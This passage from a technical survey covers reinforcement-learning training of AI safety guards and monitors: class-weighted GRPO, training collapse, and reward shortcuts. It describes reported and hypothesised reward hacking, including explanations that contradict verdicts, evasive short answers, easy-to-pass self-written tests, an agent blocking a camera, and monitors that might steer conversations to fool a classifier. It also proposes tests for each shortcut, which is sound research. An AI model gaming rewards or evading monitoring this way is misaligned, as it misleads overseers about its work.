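Here $|\mathcal B|$ is the number of examples in the batch and $n_{Y_i}$ is the number with the same label as example $i$. In a batch of 64 with 16 unsafe examples, each unsafe example has a weight of 2 and each safe one has a weight of 0.67 before the limits apply, so both classes have the same total weight.

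The second factor depends on the accuracy gap in the current batch, $\Delta=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{safe}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{unsafe}}$. Training subtracts a target gap, ignores small differences (the deadband is 0.02) and limits large ones. The result, $\bar\Delta$, sets the weight:

$$\omega_i=\begin{cases}1+\lambda\max(-\bar\Delta,0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is safe}\\ 1+\lambda\max(\bar\Delta,0) & \text{if example } i \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

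With $\lambda=2$, StepGuard's setting, and a target of zero, suppose the guard is right on 75% of safe examples and 88% of unsafe ones. The gap is −0.13, so safe examples get a weight of 1.26 and unsafe ones keep a weight of 1. The final advantage is

$$A'_{i,j}=c_i\,\omega_i\,A_{i,j}$$

Both factors are positive, so they change the strength of an update but never its direction.

StepGuard's reinforcement learning data were also balanced, which leaves the class-count factor $c_i$ close to 1 in most batches, so most of the adjustment must have come from the accuracy gap. In a separate test without the accuracy factor, changing the mix from one-quarter safe examples to three-quarters changed F1 by 1.92 points under plain GRPO and by 0.74 points with the class-count factor.

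The measured gap is noisy. A batch of 64 inputs contains about 32 of each class, and if the eight verdicts on an input usually agree, chance alone could move the gap by roughly ten points. A deadband of two points removes little of this noise, so the correction probably works through its average effect over many batches.

### What the correction changed

The ablation compares Balance-GRPO with plain GRPO and two simpler remedies. The first remedy raises the share of safe examples to 70%, and the second fixes the weights at 1.5 for safe examples and 0.5 for unsafe ones.

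| Training | Safe examples correct | Unsafe examples correct | Size of gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.3% | 91.1% | 21.8 | 79.7% |
| Plain GRPO | 75.3% | 88.3% | 13.0 | 81.5% |
| 70% safe examples | 84.5% | 76.2% | 8.3 | 81.4% |
| GRPO with fixed weights | 85.4% | 77.5% | 7.9 | 81.8% |
| Balance-GRPO | 78.4% | 86.4% | 8.0 | 82.2% |

Balance-GRPO reduced the gap from 13.0 points to 8.0. The simpler remedies made an overly strict guard too lenient, producing gaps of about the same size in the other direction. A correction that responds to measured accuracy can weaken as the gap closes, whereas fixed weights continue to apply the same correction.

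Compared with plain GRPO, accuracy rose by 3.1 points on safe examples and fell by 1.9 points on unsafe ones, so most of the change was a shift toward labeling examples safe. A different decision threshold might have produced much of this shift without new training, but the ablation does not include that comparison.

The shift had a larger effect when StepGuard protected a working agent. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are tests in which attackers plant instructions in the material that an agent reads. Replacing plain GRPO with Balance-GRPO raised utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes, by 5.4 points to 90.7% on AgentDojo and by 6.7 points to 66.7% on AgentDyn. Attack success rose by only 0.3 points on each. On 100 execution traces that people had checked, correct verdicts rose from 75 to 82, with gains on both safe and unsafe traces. This is better evidence of improved judgement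 than the ablation, though the gain is only seven traces.

The finished guard had an average accuracy of 83.0% on complete trajectories, level with GPT-5.4, and 84.8% on single steps, where GPT-5.4 had 81.3%. Its results with a working agent were as follows:

| Test | Attack success or harm, no guard | With StepGuard | Tasks completed, no guard | With StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 25.1 | 1.2 | 89.7 | 90.7 |
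| AgentDyn | 21.2 | 9.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| AgentHarm | 22.8 | 3.4 | 70.9 | 52.8 |

Across the first two tests, StepGuard reduced average attack success by 77.3% and average utility by 2.8 points. On AgentHarm, where the users themselves make malicious requests, it lowered the agent's completion rate on benign tasks by 18 points, so a guard that is well balanced on planted instructions can still be too strict elsewhere.

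These utility figures also depend on what a block does. TurnGate ends the conversation when it blocks, while StepGuard returns a message to the agent, which can try another action, so a false alarm need not end the task.

### Groups with identical scores

Class weights have no effect when every response in a group has the same score, because the advantages they multiply are all zero. This can keep a guard biased towards passing, since training rarely samples the blocks that would correct it. If a guard blocks at an unsafe turn only 5% of the time, all eight sampled verdicts will be Pass in 66% of groups. If it blocks only 1% of the time, this rises to 92%.

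Normalising rewards over a whole dialogue avoids a complete loss of training signal. If the guard passes all ten turns of the earlier example, with rewards of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a mistake, the nine correct passes each get an advantage of +0.33 and the tenth gets −3. But if the guard gave Pass a 99% probability on the tenth turn, the penalty hardly changes that probability, because with two possible actions the update from a sampled Pass is proportional to the probability of Block, which here is 1%.

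Even when rewards contribute nothing to an update, the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, can still change the model. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) measured this in *RAGEN-2*, using agents trained with reinforcement learning. They sorted prompts by how much the reward varied between attempts at the same prompt. The part of the update from rewards grew with this variance, while the part from the KL penalty and entropy bonus stayed about the same. In four further training runs, each restricted to a different quarter of the sorted prompts, agents performed worse the less the reward varied.

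Their remedy is to discard low-variance prompts before each update. This raised GRPO's average peak success across four tasks by 3.7 points, but lowered the result on one of them by 3.0 points. The filter is risky for training a guard because it would remove the unsafe turns the guard always misses along with the safe turns it always gets right. StepSafe's self-distillation at least provides a signal on those misses.

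A group with nearly identical scores has a different problem, because dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies minor differences. Suppose seven of StepGuard's eight responses are fully correct and the eighth has the right safety label but the wrong risk category. The rewards are seven 1s and a 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Now suppose the eighth response instead calls an unsafe action safe and scores 0. The standard deviation doubles to 0.33, which cancels the larger mistake:

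| Eighth response | Its reward | Its advantage | Advantage of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong category | 0.5 | −2.65 | +0.38 |
| Wrong safety label | 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

Training penalizes a wrong category as heavily as a missed attack. Without the division, the penalty for a missed attack would be −0.875, twice the −0.4375 for a wrong category.

Leaving out the division by the standard deviation of rewards may still be unsafe on other tasks. Wang and colleagues also tested Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops both this division and the division by output length. Its peak results were close to GRPO's on three tasks, but on FrozenLake, where only success earned a reward, it reached 23.2%, compared with 70.9% for GRPO. A gap on one task is not enough to tell which change was responsible, or whether the run simply failed.

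*What Broke & Why* also warns that a training loss near zero does not mean the model has finished learning. Advantages measured from a group's average reward sum to zero, and they are all zero when every reward in the group is the same, so the loss can be small at any stage of training. The guide recommends tracking the spread of rewards and the share of groups with no spread.

### Collapse during training

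*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of agents that search for information, states that PPO and GRPO are stable in single-turn training but often become unstable in multi-turn training. When this happens, rewards drop, outputs become invalid, and the model stops varying its answers.

Much of the evidence comes from *RAGEN*, in which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with half a billion parameters on three simple games and a larger model on an online-shopping task, giving each run one total reward. In two of the games, Bandit and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed under both PPO and GRPO. PPO took longer to collapse in those two, but GRPO was more stable on FrozenLake, the third game. Neither collapsed on the shopping task, where the model was much stronger at the start.

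Early in training on Bandit, the model gave varied reasons for its choices, but later it repeated a few fixed phrases. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. Training reinforces a pattern that has earned reward, so the model samples fewer alternatives, and the rewards then contain less information about what else might work.

In the FrozenLake run with PPO, the spread of rewards dropped sharply at step 40, well before the average reward began to fall at about step 90. The size of the gradient spiked when performance collapsed, and recovery was unlikely after that. Training only on the half of the prompts with the most varied rewards prevented the collapse in that setting, but GRPO benefited less from this filtering.

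Training can also collapse on single-turn tasks, so the survey's division between single-turn and multi-turn training is too simple. It collapsed on Bandit, a single-turn game, and on a single-turn arithmetic task in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?* (2026). On the arithmetic task, plain GRPO with a three-billion-parameter model ended at 7.7% accuracy on two of four seeds and at 43–47% on the other two. If half of all runs fail like this, a researcher who trains two equally good methods once each has a 50% chance of seeing one fail and the other succeed.

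Turn-level rewards don't guarantee stable training either. Wei and colleagues' search agents varied less between runs when rewarded at each turn, but *What Broke & Why* reports a loss of 14 percentage points from simple per-turn rewards and recommends calibrating them.

A model's reasoning can also deteriorate while it still looks varied. In what *RAGEN-2* calls template collapse, a model words its reasoning differently each time, but the reasoning no longer depends on the input. If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety splits into two parts:

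$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

Entropy, the usual check, measures $H(Z\mid X)$, how varied the responses to one input are. Template collapse lowers $I(X;Z)$, how much the reasoning reflects its input. Wang and colleagues estimate $I(X;Z)$ by checking which input in a batch makes a piece of reasoning most probable. With 64 inputs, reasoning that fits all of them equally well is matched to the correct input only 1.6% of the time. In their runs, this measure fell before task success did, while entropy stayed high. Across runs, the measure correlated modestly with success (0.39 for the best version), while entropy had a slightly negative correlation.

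The same test would also work for guards that explain their verdicts. An explanation such as "This action involves sensitive data and needs care" fits thousands of steps and can accompany either verdict. TurnGate outputs a single digit, so the equivalent would be giving every prefix the same answer.

RAGEN's early warning, a shrinking spread of rewards, is harder to use on a guard because the spread should also shrink as the guard improves on routine turns. On more than half of the prefixes that Gu and colleagues sampled, StepSafe's verdicts were all correct before reinforcement learning began. A developer would learn more by tracking the spread on unsafe turns separately, along with the block rate for each class.

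### Stored text and stored decisions

A developer can train a guard on recorded dialogues without reusing its old decisions. StepSafe and StepGuard sample new decisions from the current guard throughout training, whereas stored decisions become outdated as the guard changes.

If the original guard blocked at a certain turn with probability 0.05 and the current one does so with probability 0.5, the ratio in the clipped objective is 10. If the stored block was correct and has a positive advantage, it has no further effect, because the ratio is far above the limit of 1.2. If the block was wrong and has an advantage of −2, ordinary clipping does not limit it, so its term in the objective is −20. Outdated decisions therefore tend to pull the guard back towards its earlier behaviour. StepSafe's training adds a limit that would stop such a term at −6, although the ratio should rarely get that high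 with fresh verdicts. *RAGEN* found that agents trained better when they sampled new runs more often.

Even when the verdicts are fresh, the conversation text is fixed. It includes what happened after a Pass, but not what would happen after a Block or an Ask, because neither occurred in the recorded conversation. In use, when StepGuard blocks a tool call, the agent receives feedback and may try something else, which the guard must then judge. StepGen's trajectories include agents that refuse a risky action or find a safe alternative unprompted, but none that respond to a block.

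Training on only one part of a conversation causes a similar mismatch. *MTSA* (2025), which concerns the safety training of assistants, warns that learning only from the last round of a dialogue makes the training inputs differ from those the model receives in use. A guard trained only on complete dialogues would have the same difficulty when judging just the first three turns. In StepGuard's supervised stage, adding labels on partial trajectories raised average accuracy from 80.4% to 83.8% with the same number of examples. The test used complete trajectories, so training on partial ones seems to teach the guard something about where risk begins, as well as preparing it for unfinished input.

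### Repeated runs and training curves for guards

There is very little evidence on how stable guard training is. StepSafe appears to be the only guard with published results from several training seeds. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for utility and 0.6 for violations not stopped in time. This suggests that ordinary variation is small, but a failure that occurs in one run in ten would have a 73% chance of not appearing in three. TurnGate's results come from one seed, and StepGuard's come from three repeated tests of the same trained model, which measure variation in testing rather than in training.

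StepGuard and StepSafe both include training curves. StepGuard's start from an untrained model that is heavily biased towards labelling examples safe, classifying 98.9% of safe examples correctly but 22.2% of unsafe ones. Balance-GRPO closed the gap between these two accuracies faster than plain GRPO and kept a higher F1. This suggests that Balance-GRPO can correct a bias towards either label.

Gu and colleagues tested three methods on 750 validation trajectories every ten steps for the first 250 training steps. StepSafe improved on both safe and unsafe trajectories. As training went on, trajectory-level GRPO flagged fewer safe trajectories but missed more violations, while GiGPO swung between the two kinds of error. After step 150, the standard deviation of StepSafe's J was less than half that of trajectory-level GRPO and less than a third of GiGPO's.

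This favours StepSafe's training as a whole but does not isolate the effect of step-level credit, because the full method also includes self-distillation and equal class weights. Gu and colleagues point to their separate test of four credit methods as the controlled comparison. Variation within one run is also different from variation between runs.

Checkpoint selection can hide further instability. Gu and colleagues trained each run for 500 steps and reported the checkpoint with the best validation J, and StepGuard also used validation data to select checkpoints. If a run peaked at step 200 and then deteriorated, the reported score would not show the decline.

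## Shortcuts that per-turn rewards invite or prevent

A guard can train without collapsing, improve on every logged measure, and still learn the wrong thing. A reward shortcut, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that earns reward without doing what the developer wanted. Shortcuts can come from the way a reward adds up over turns, from the scorer, or from clues in the training data that tend to accompany the right answer. Researchers have observed only a few of these shortcuts in trained guards. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and from chat models trained to resist attacks themselves. Some shortcuts follow from a reward's formula, but nobody has reported them.

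### Payment by the step

Adding up step rewards can reward a model for taking more steps. In a hypothetical example, each correct step scores 0.9 and a correct final answer adds 1. A correct five-step solution scores 5.5, while twenty correct but pointless steps followed by a wrong answer score 18.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao et al., 2024) reports that models in training could earn high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps, and that some ended up worse than models rewarded only for right answers. It proposes two remedies that limit the total reward. One subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so extra steps never add reward. The other rewards the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, so a long string of steps that all score 0.9 earns almost nothing.

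Cheng and colleagues traced the problem to summing rewards in their 2025 paper *Stop Summation*. They replace the sum of future rewards with the minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst remaining step. In the example, the correct solution scores 0.9 and the padded one scores 0, because its wrong answer gets the lowest reward. In their experiments, training with sums collapsed almost at once. Models trained with the minimum did about as well as those trained on checked final answers, with about 30% as many training steps. Some reward hacking remained, and adding a small share of checked answers reduced it further.

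A guard on recorded dialogues can't invent turns, but under rewards like TurnGate's it can collect more of them by passing. Runs A, B and C from the earlier four-turn dialogue, with every coefficient set to 1, show what other ways of combining the rewards would do:

| Run | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Half minimum, half mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (blocks at turn 4, correctly) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B (never blocks) | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.25 |
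| C (blocks at turn 2) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The sum and the mean of the turn rewards rank the miss above the early block unless the miss penalty is above 3. The minimum gives the two runs the same score when the penalty is 1, so any higher penalty ranks the miss last, however long the dialogue is.

The last column follows a formula from Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, who train an assistant that discusses images with users. A judging model scores each reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and training merges these into one reward $r_t$ per turn. The score for a dialogue of $T$ turns is

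$$R=\lambda\min_{1\le t\le T}r_t+(1-\lambda)\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. With the minimum alone, a dialogue with one bad reply would score the same as a dialogue full of equally bad ones, and the mean restores that difference. With $\lambda=0.5$, the miss penalty in the guard example has to be above 1.4, or above 1.73 if closure comes at turn 10.

Removing this formula from training lowered the three-billion-parameter assistant's average safety score from 55.54 to 51.09 and its helpfulness from 70.24 to 65.91. The test does not separate the effect of the minimum from that of the mean. Hu and colleagues score each turn but give the combined score to every reply in the dialogue, so their method does not assign credit to individual turns.

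When a guard is scored by its minimum per-turn reward, one wrong label can determine the score of a whole run. Labels are least certain near the closure turn, so a developer who uses the minimum needs cleaner labels than one who uses the mean.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing in conversational safety to a direct report of per-turn reward going wrong. Ma and colleagues trained chat models to write a line about the user's intent and then a decision, Comply or Refuse, before each reply. The decision line serves the same purpose as a guard's verdict, though these models are not separate guards. Training normally rewards only the last turn, where the attacker asks for the harmful content. When they spread that reward over all the turns, the model became less safe and refused fewer harmless prompts than any other version. They argue that easy turns dominate a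 per-turn signal and push the model towards complying with everything. But they had no label for each turn, so this is weak evidence about scoring every turn against its own correct answer.

### When a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged

Some per-turn bonuses are safe to add. Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which ones in 1999, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. One of their examples is a simulated bicycle whose rider earned reward for moving towards a goal and lost nothing for moving away from it. The rider learned to circle near the start. Their solution, potential-based shaping, assigns a number $\Phi(x)$, the potential, to every situation $x$ and adds

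$$F(x_t,x_{t+1})=\gamma\,\Phi(x_{t+1})-\Phi(x_t)$$

to the reward for moving from $x_t$ to $x_{t+1}$. Over a run of $T$ turns, everything but the two ends cancels:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}F(x_t,x_{t+1})=\gamma^{T}\Phi(x_{T+1})-\Phi(x_1)$$

If the potential is zero once the run has ended, the bonuses add up to $-\Phi(x_1)$ whatever the policy does, so the best policy stays the same. A bicycle that goes round in a circle gets no net bonus, because the penalty for moving away from the goal cancels the bonus for moving toward it (apart from discounting). Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus on moves between situations that lacks this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

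To test TurnGate's reward for passing, take $\gamma=1$ and start from the objective, which values only the finished run. A bonus of +1 for each pass has the right form if the potential equals the number of passes so far. The potential must return to zero when the run ends, however, so the guard has to pay back everything it has collected:

| Run | Value under the objective | Bonuses for passing | Paid back at the end | Total |
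|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | −3 | +1 |
| B | −1 | +3 | −3 | −1 |
| C | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

TurnGate's reward for passing a turn is never offset later, so it fails the test. This matters when the guard cannot identify the closure turn with certainty. If it could, blocking exactly there would still earn the most. Suppose the current turn is the closure turn with probability 0.6, and otherwise the dialogue is benign and has three more turns. Under the objective, blocking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and passing is worth −0.2, so the guard should block. With a reward for every pass, blocking is still worth 0.2, but passing is worth −0.6 + 0.4 × 4 = 1, so the guard should pass.

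The shortcut is expected but has not been observed in TurnGate, where reinforcement learning made the guard block earlier and miss less. Discounting and normalisation both reduce the value of future passes, and the miss penalty may have been large.

Adding the offsetting term would not be enough to restore the guarantee in TurnGate's training, because the formula must also use the same discount as the training, $\gamma\lambda$. Normalisation can also break the guarantee if training subtracts a group mean from every reward before summing them. Each extra turn then adds a fixed penalty or bonus, a kind of reward that the theorem's guarantee does not cover.

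A simpler fix is to give no reward for a pass until a benign dialogue ends, and then to give a single reward. TurnGate's supervised stage weights its labels by reward size, so the developer would also have to set those weights separately, or nearly all the Pass examples would get a weight of zero. This shortcut does not arise in StepSafe because it never adds up rewards over later steps.

### Checking a label or asking a judge

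The most clearly documented shortcut in a guard involves its explanations. The guard in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* labels a single message and explains the label. When its developers tried rewarding keyword overlap with a reference answer, the reward came close to its maximum of 1.0 within six training steps. In their example, the guard labels a message harmless but then explains that the user wants to find venues that ignore age checks on alcohol, which makes the request harmful. This contradiction did not lower the reward because only the wording of the label counted.

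That contradiction could affect what the assistant does. The system adds the guard's explanation to the user's message as advice, but leaves it out when the guard judges the message plainly harmless, so the warning in the example would never reach the assistant.

The developers replaced the keyword reward with a judging model, which gives 1 only if an output passes three checks:

- it contains exactly one valid label;
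- the label matches the correct one;
- the explanation broadly agrees with the label and with the reference explanation.

A program could do the first two checks, and only the third needs a model. The published comparison shows only the two reward curves over the first six steps, so it is good evidence that the keyword reward was too easy to earn, but it doesn't show how much worse the resulting guard would have been. A judging model with similar instructions also graded the finished guard, so the guard's accuracy may include some skill at satisfying such judges.

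The main reward in StepGuard and GuardReasoner-Omni comes from a string comparison between the guard's verdict and the correct label, so a persuasive explanation cannot earn that reward for a wrong verdict. But the rewards do not depend on whether the explanation supports the verdict, so an operator who reads the explanations cannot assume that it does.

Ma and colleagues trained chat models with both kinds of reward. Their rule gives 1 if the decision on the last turn matches the known nature of the conversation and the reply is not empty. Their alternative uses a classifier that scores the reply for harmfulness. The safety figures below are averages over five test sets, and the refusal figures come from XSTest and XSB, two tests for unnecessary refusals.

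| Model | Reward | Safe replies | Refusals, XSTest | Refusals, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Rule | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Classifier | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Rule | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Classifier | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

Training with the classifier produced the safer Llama model, while training with the rule produced the safer Qwen model. Ma and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The comparison is also confounded, because models trained with the classifier could redirect the user, an option the rule must exclude since it allows only one correct answer. At most, the results show that a simple rule can compete with a judging model when the nature of each conversation is known in advance.

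They also found only moderate agreement among six external models that judged 3,738 dialogues, with many disagreements on individual cases. This supports using a rule, because a reward from any one of those models would train the classifier to repeat that model's mistakes.

Under a rule that checks only the decision, a model could write Refuse and then help anyway. Ma and colleagues found no sign of this. When they overwrote the decision with Refuse on 104 attack requests, every reply was safe, even before training. Overwriting it with Comply made the untrained models unsafe, but the trained ones stayed far safer. This is reassuring about safety, but it also shows that a trained model's reply can differ from its stated decision. A separate guard has less of this problem because its verdict takes effect directly.

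### Outputs that avoid a proper score

Developers also have to decide how to score an output that software cannot read. In *TRACE: Trajectory Aware Reasoning for Multi-Turn Adversarial Conversation Evaluation*, Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026) use a strict format gate. (Tao and colleagues' TRACE is an unrelated method that assigns credit to tool calls.) Miah, Anika and colleagues train a chat model to write a structured assessment before each reply, including signs of manipulation, a risk score from 1 to 5 and a choice to allow, answer cautiously or decline. They score each turn's output separately, using labels from another model.

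An output must meet five conditions to pass the gate. It must contain an assessment block in a standard data format, the block must have all six required fields, and the reply must stand between its own markers. The risk score must be a whole number from 1 to 5, and the data must parse without errors. An output that fails any condition gets −2 on all three parts of the reward and does not go to the judging model.

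The size of the penalty matters because a readable output can score as low as −1. If an unreadable output scored 0, a model likely to get a hard case wrong could score higher by breaking the format. GuardReasoner-Omni gives unreadable outputs 0, but that is also its lowest score for readable ones, so breaking the format gains nothing. If the 0.1 penalty in the appendix of StepSafe's paper were the only penalty for an unreadable verdict, a guard likely to earn −1 for a wrong verdict would score higher by writing nonsense.

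A severe penalty for unreadable outputs has a small side effect under group comparison. Suppose seven of eight outputs are readable but completely wrong, scoring −1 each, and the eighth is unreadable and scores −2. The mean is −1.125, so each wrong output has an advantage of +0.125 and training slightly reinforces it. This should matter only early in training, while unreadable outputs are common.

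The gate checks only the form of the assessment. To check whether the assessment is sensible, Miah and colleagues rely partly on a judging model, which rates a reply for compliance, substance and harmfulness. When the correct action is to decline, the reward averages the three ratings, each on a scale from −1 to +1. Suppose the judge mistakenly rates a harmful answer as harmless because it is presented as fiction. The answer still complies and has substance, so it scores (−1 − 1 + 1)/3, or about −0.33.

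The way Miah and colleagues handle failed judgements may be exploitable. If the judging model returns nothing usable after two retries, the reply is rated by default as a refusal with no substance and borderline harm. On a turn where the model should decline, those ratings average +0.67, so a reply that reliably made the judging model fail could earn a good score without refusing. Miah and colleagues don't report this happening, and a developer could prevent it by excluding replies with failed judgements from the update.

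Chat models can also avoid a bad score by writing very little. Miah and colleagues state that without a correction, their model drifts towards short, empty answers on turns that need a substantive one, because a longer answer gives the judge more to penalize. They multiply positive rewards on those turns by a factor that rises from 0.7 to 1 as the answer approaches the length of a reference answer. The factor stays at 1 beyond that length, so padding does not increase the reward. They give no figures for training without this correction. A guard could similarly avoid a bad score by giving explanations too vague to be wrong.

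### Topics, tools and turn numbers

A guard can earn its full reward honestly, in the sense that every verdict is correct, and still rely on the wrong evidence. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* reports a case. When the harmless examples for reinforcement learning resembled those used in fine-tuning, the guard reached a nearly perfect training reward but became less accurate on harmless test messages. It had probably learned to recognise familiar kinds of data instead of harmlessness. The developers then added harmless datasets that the guard had not seen in fine-tuning:

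| Training | Harmless messages correct | Harmful messages correct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 68.99% | 97.78% |
| Reinforcement learning with one new dataset | 75.24% | 95.95% |
| With seven new datasets | 87.53% | 84.28% |
| With balanced categories as well | 95.08% | 85.95% |

Much of the change from one new dataset to seven was a shift towards answering "harmless", since the average of the two columns rose only from 85.6% to 85.9%. Balancing the categories then raised the average to 90.5%. The guard judges single messages, so this shortcut does not depend on how a developer divides reward between turns.

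Per-turn labels make a topic less useful as a clue. If a guard gets one label for a whole conversation and most conversations about explosives in the data are harmful, it can score well by blocking every conversation about explosives. With a label for each turn, the guard loses reward each time it wrongly blocks an earlier turn of a harmful dialogue, where the topic is already present but the right answer is Pass. The topic can still help the guard tell harmful dialogues from benign ones, but it can't identify the closure turn.

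Matched benign examples weaken the clue further if they match on the right feature. Ma and colleagues matched their benign dialogues to the harmful ones in surface form and depth, so length should not reveal which dialogues are harmful. They did not match topics, since the harmful dialogues pursue known harmful requests and the benign ones come from a general collection of chats. After training, refusals on XSTest at least doubled, as one would expect if the models had learned to avoid sensitive topics. Adding more of the same benign dialogues reduced unnecessary refusals only slightly.

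Miah and colleagues included 600 conversations on sensitive but harmless subjects in reinforcement learning, but not in the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it. Their Llama model's rate of full compliance on XSTest rose from 92.8% before training to 93.6% after. On PHTest, a larger set of harmless prompts that look harmful, compliance rose from 85.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 93.0% after reinforcement learning. These results are consistent with the harmless conversations reducing over-refusal, but the two projects differ in too many ways to credit the data alone.

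The same work includes a weaker test of whether the model relies on topic clues. In attacks, its model flagged signs of manipulation on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. In benign conversations, it flagged almost none. Miah and colleagues conclude that the flags respond to manipulation and not to sensitive topics. But the benign dialogues in their training data avoid sensitive topics, and if the tested ones did too, a model that reacted only to topics would give the same result. The comparison does rule out turn number as the only trigger.

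Tool names can act as clues for agent guards in the same way, so StepGen includes safe tasks that use the same tools as the unsafe ones. This matching doesn't remove differences in style. An attack program writes differently from ordinary users, and a guard trained on its output might learn to recognize the program's style. With the rule-based reward, the Llama model of Ma and colleagues replied safely to 98.8% of attacks built with methods used in training, but to only 58.5% of attacks written by people. This gap probably comes partly from the model recognizing familiar styles and partly from people being better attackers, since the untrained model also did worse against people (38.0% compared with 54.5%).

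Per-turn labels also make the turn number a more useful clue, since MTID's harmful dialogues never close at turn 1. Nobody has reported whether TurnGate uses this clue.

### Shortcuts under outcome-only reward

Outcome-only reward also encourages shortcuts, such as blocking every first message, and per-turn reward prevents some of them. Adding benign dialogues to training lowers the reward for blocking every first message, but the guard can still block early whenever an opening looks more like the harmful examples than the benign ones. Penalizing a block at any turn before closure removes the incentive to block early. TrajSafe's cap on interventions limits how often the monitor intervenes but not how early.

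Another outcome shortcut appeared when Ma and colleagues trained their chat models. Because only the total length of the conversation was limited, the models learned to use up the limit with long replies to the easy early turns. The difficult later turns then got a truncated reply or none. This strategy was presumably rewarded because a missing reply contains no harmful content.

Ma and colleagues capped each reply at 2,048 tokens. The total allowance of 12,288 tokens covered exactly six replies at the cap, but conversations could have seven turns, so the cap may not entirely remove the incentive. A separate rule gives no reward if the last reply is empty. Without it, a model could earn the label-based reward by writing Refuse and then stopping. Ma and colleagues present this second shortcut as a possibility, not something they observed.

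Credit from later turns also lets a model learn plans that exploit the reward over several steps, the problem that MONA addresses. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself, and its reward depended partly on the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write tests that were easy to pass, so the reward rose while the programs got worse. In another experiment, an agent in a grid world was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera with a box so that it could push in more. Neither the model nor the agent learned these plans when trained with MONA.

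A monitor like TrajSafe could in principle do something similar, because its advice shapes the conversation that a classifier later scores. It might learn to steer the assistant at turn 1 towards wording that the classifier tends to rate as harmless, without making the content at turn 4 any safer. Crediting each piece of advice separately would remove the incentive to use early advice this way. Nobody has reported such behaviour in a monitor.

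Guards that train on recorded text, such as StepSafe, cannot make later rewards easier to earn in this way, so local credit prevents little for them. MONA also does not stop shortcuts within a single decision. For example, a guard whose explanation contradicts its label gets the undeserved reward immediately, whatever happens at later turns.

### Tests for each shortcut

Most of these shortcuts would raise the training reward, so a developer needs measurements that the reward does not include.

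| Shortcut | Evidence so far | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Passing to collect more rewards | Seen as extra steps in mathematics; expected in guards | Track the value of finished runs alongside the summed reward and look for a gap |
| Explanations that contradict the verdict | Reported in a guard | Hide the verdict and have a reader infer it from the explanation |
| Unreadable outputs or failed judgements | Expected | Count both separately for harmful and harmless inputs |
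| Satisfying one particular judge | Expected | Score the outputs with people and with models not used in training |
| Very short answers | Reported in a chat model | Compare length and substance on harmless inputs before and after training |
| Recognising familiar data | Reported in a guard | Test on harmless data from new sources |
| Reacting to topics | Suggested by refusals in chat models | Keep the topic and change only the request that decides the label |
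| Reacting to tool names | Expected | Rename the tools, or use the same tools safely |
| Reacting to the turn number | Expected | Add harmless exchanges before the closure turn |
| Blocking at once | Expected | Report the turn of each block together with the benign pass rate |
| Using up the length allowance early | Reported in a chat model | Measure reply length and completion at each turn |
| Exploiting the reward over several steps | Seen in agents; expected in live monitors | Train with and without credit from later turns, then compare on an independent measure |

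The first test takes almost no extra work for TurnGate, because its objective already assigns a value to every finished run. If the summed reward keeps rising while that value stays flat, the guard is probably gaining reward from extra passes.

A researcher could test whether a guard relies on turn numbers using only a trained guard, such as the published TurnGate model. They could take harmful dialogues from MTID, add one, two or three harmless exchanges on the same subject before the closure turn, and record the probability of Block at that turn. The added exchanges give the user nothing useful, so the correct decision stays the same. If the probability moved steadily with the number of exchanges, the guard would be relying on position or length. A second set of dialogues whose first message already asks for everything would show whether the guard has learned that turn 1 is always safe.
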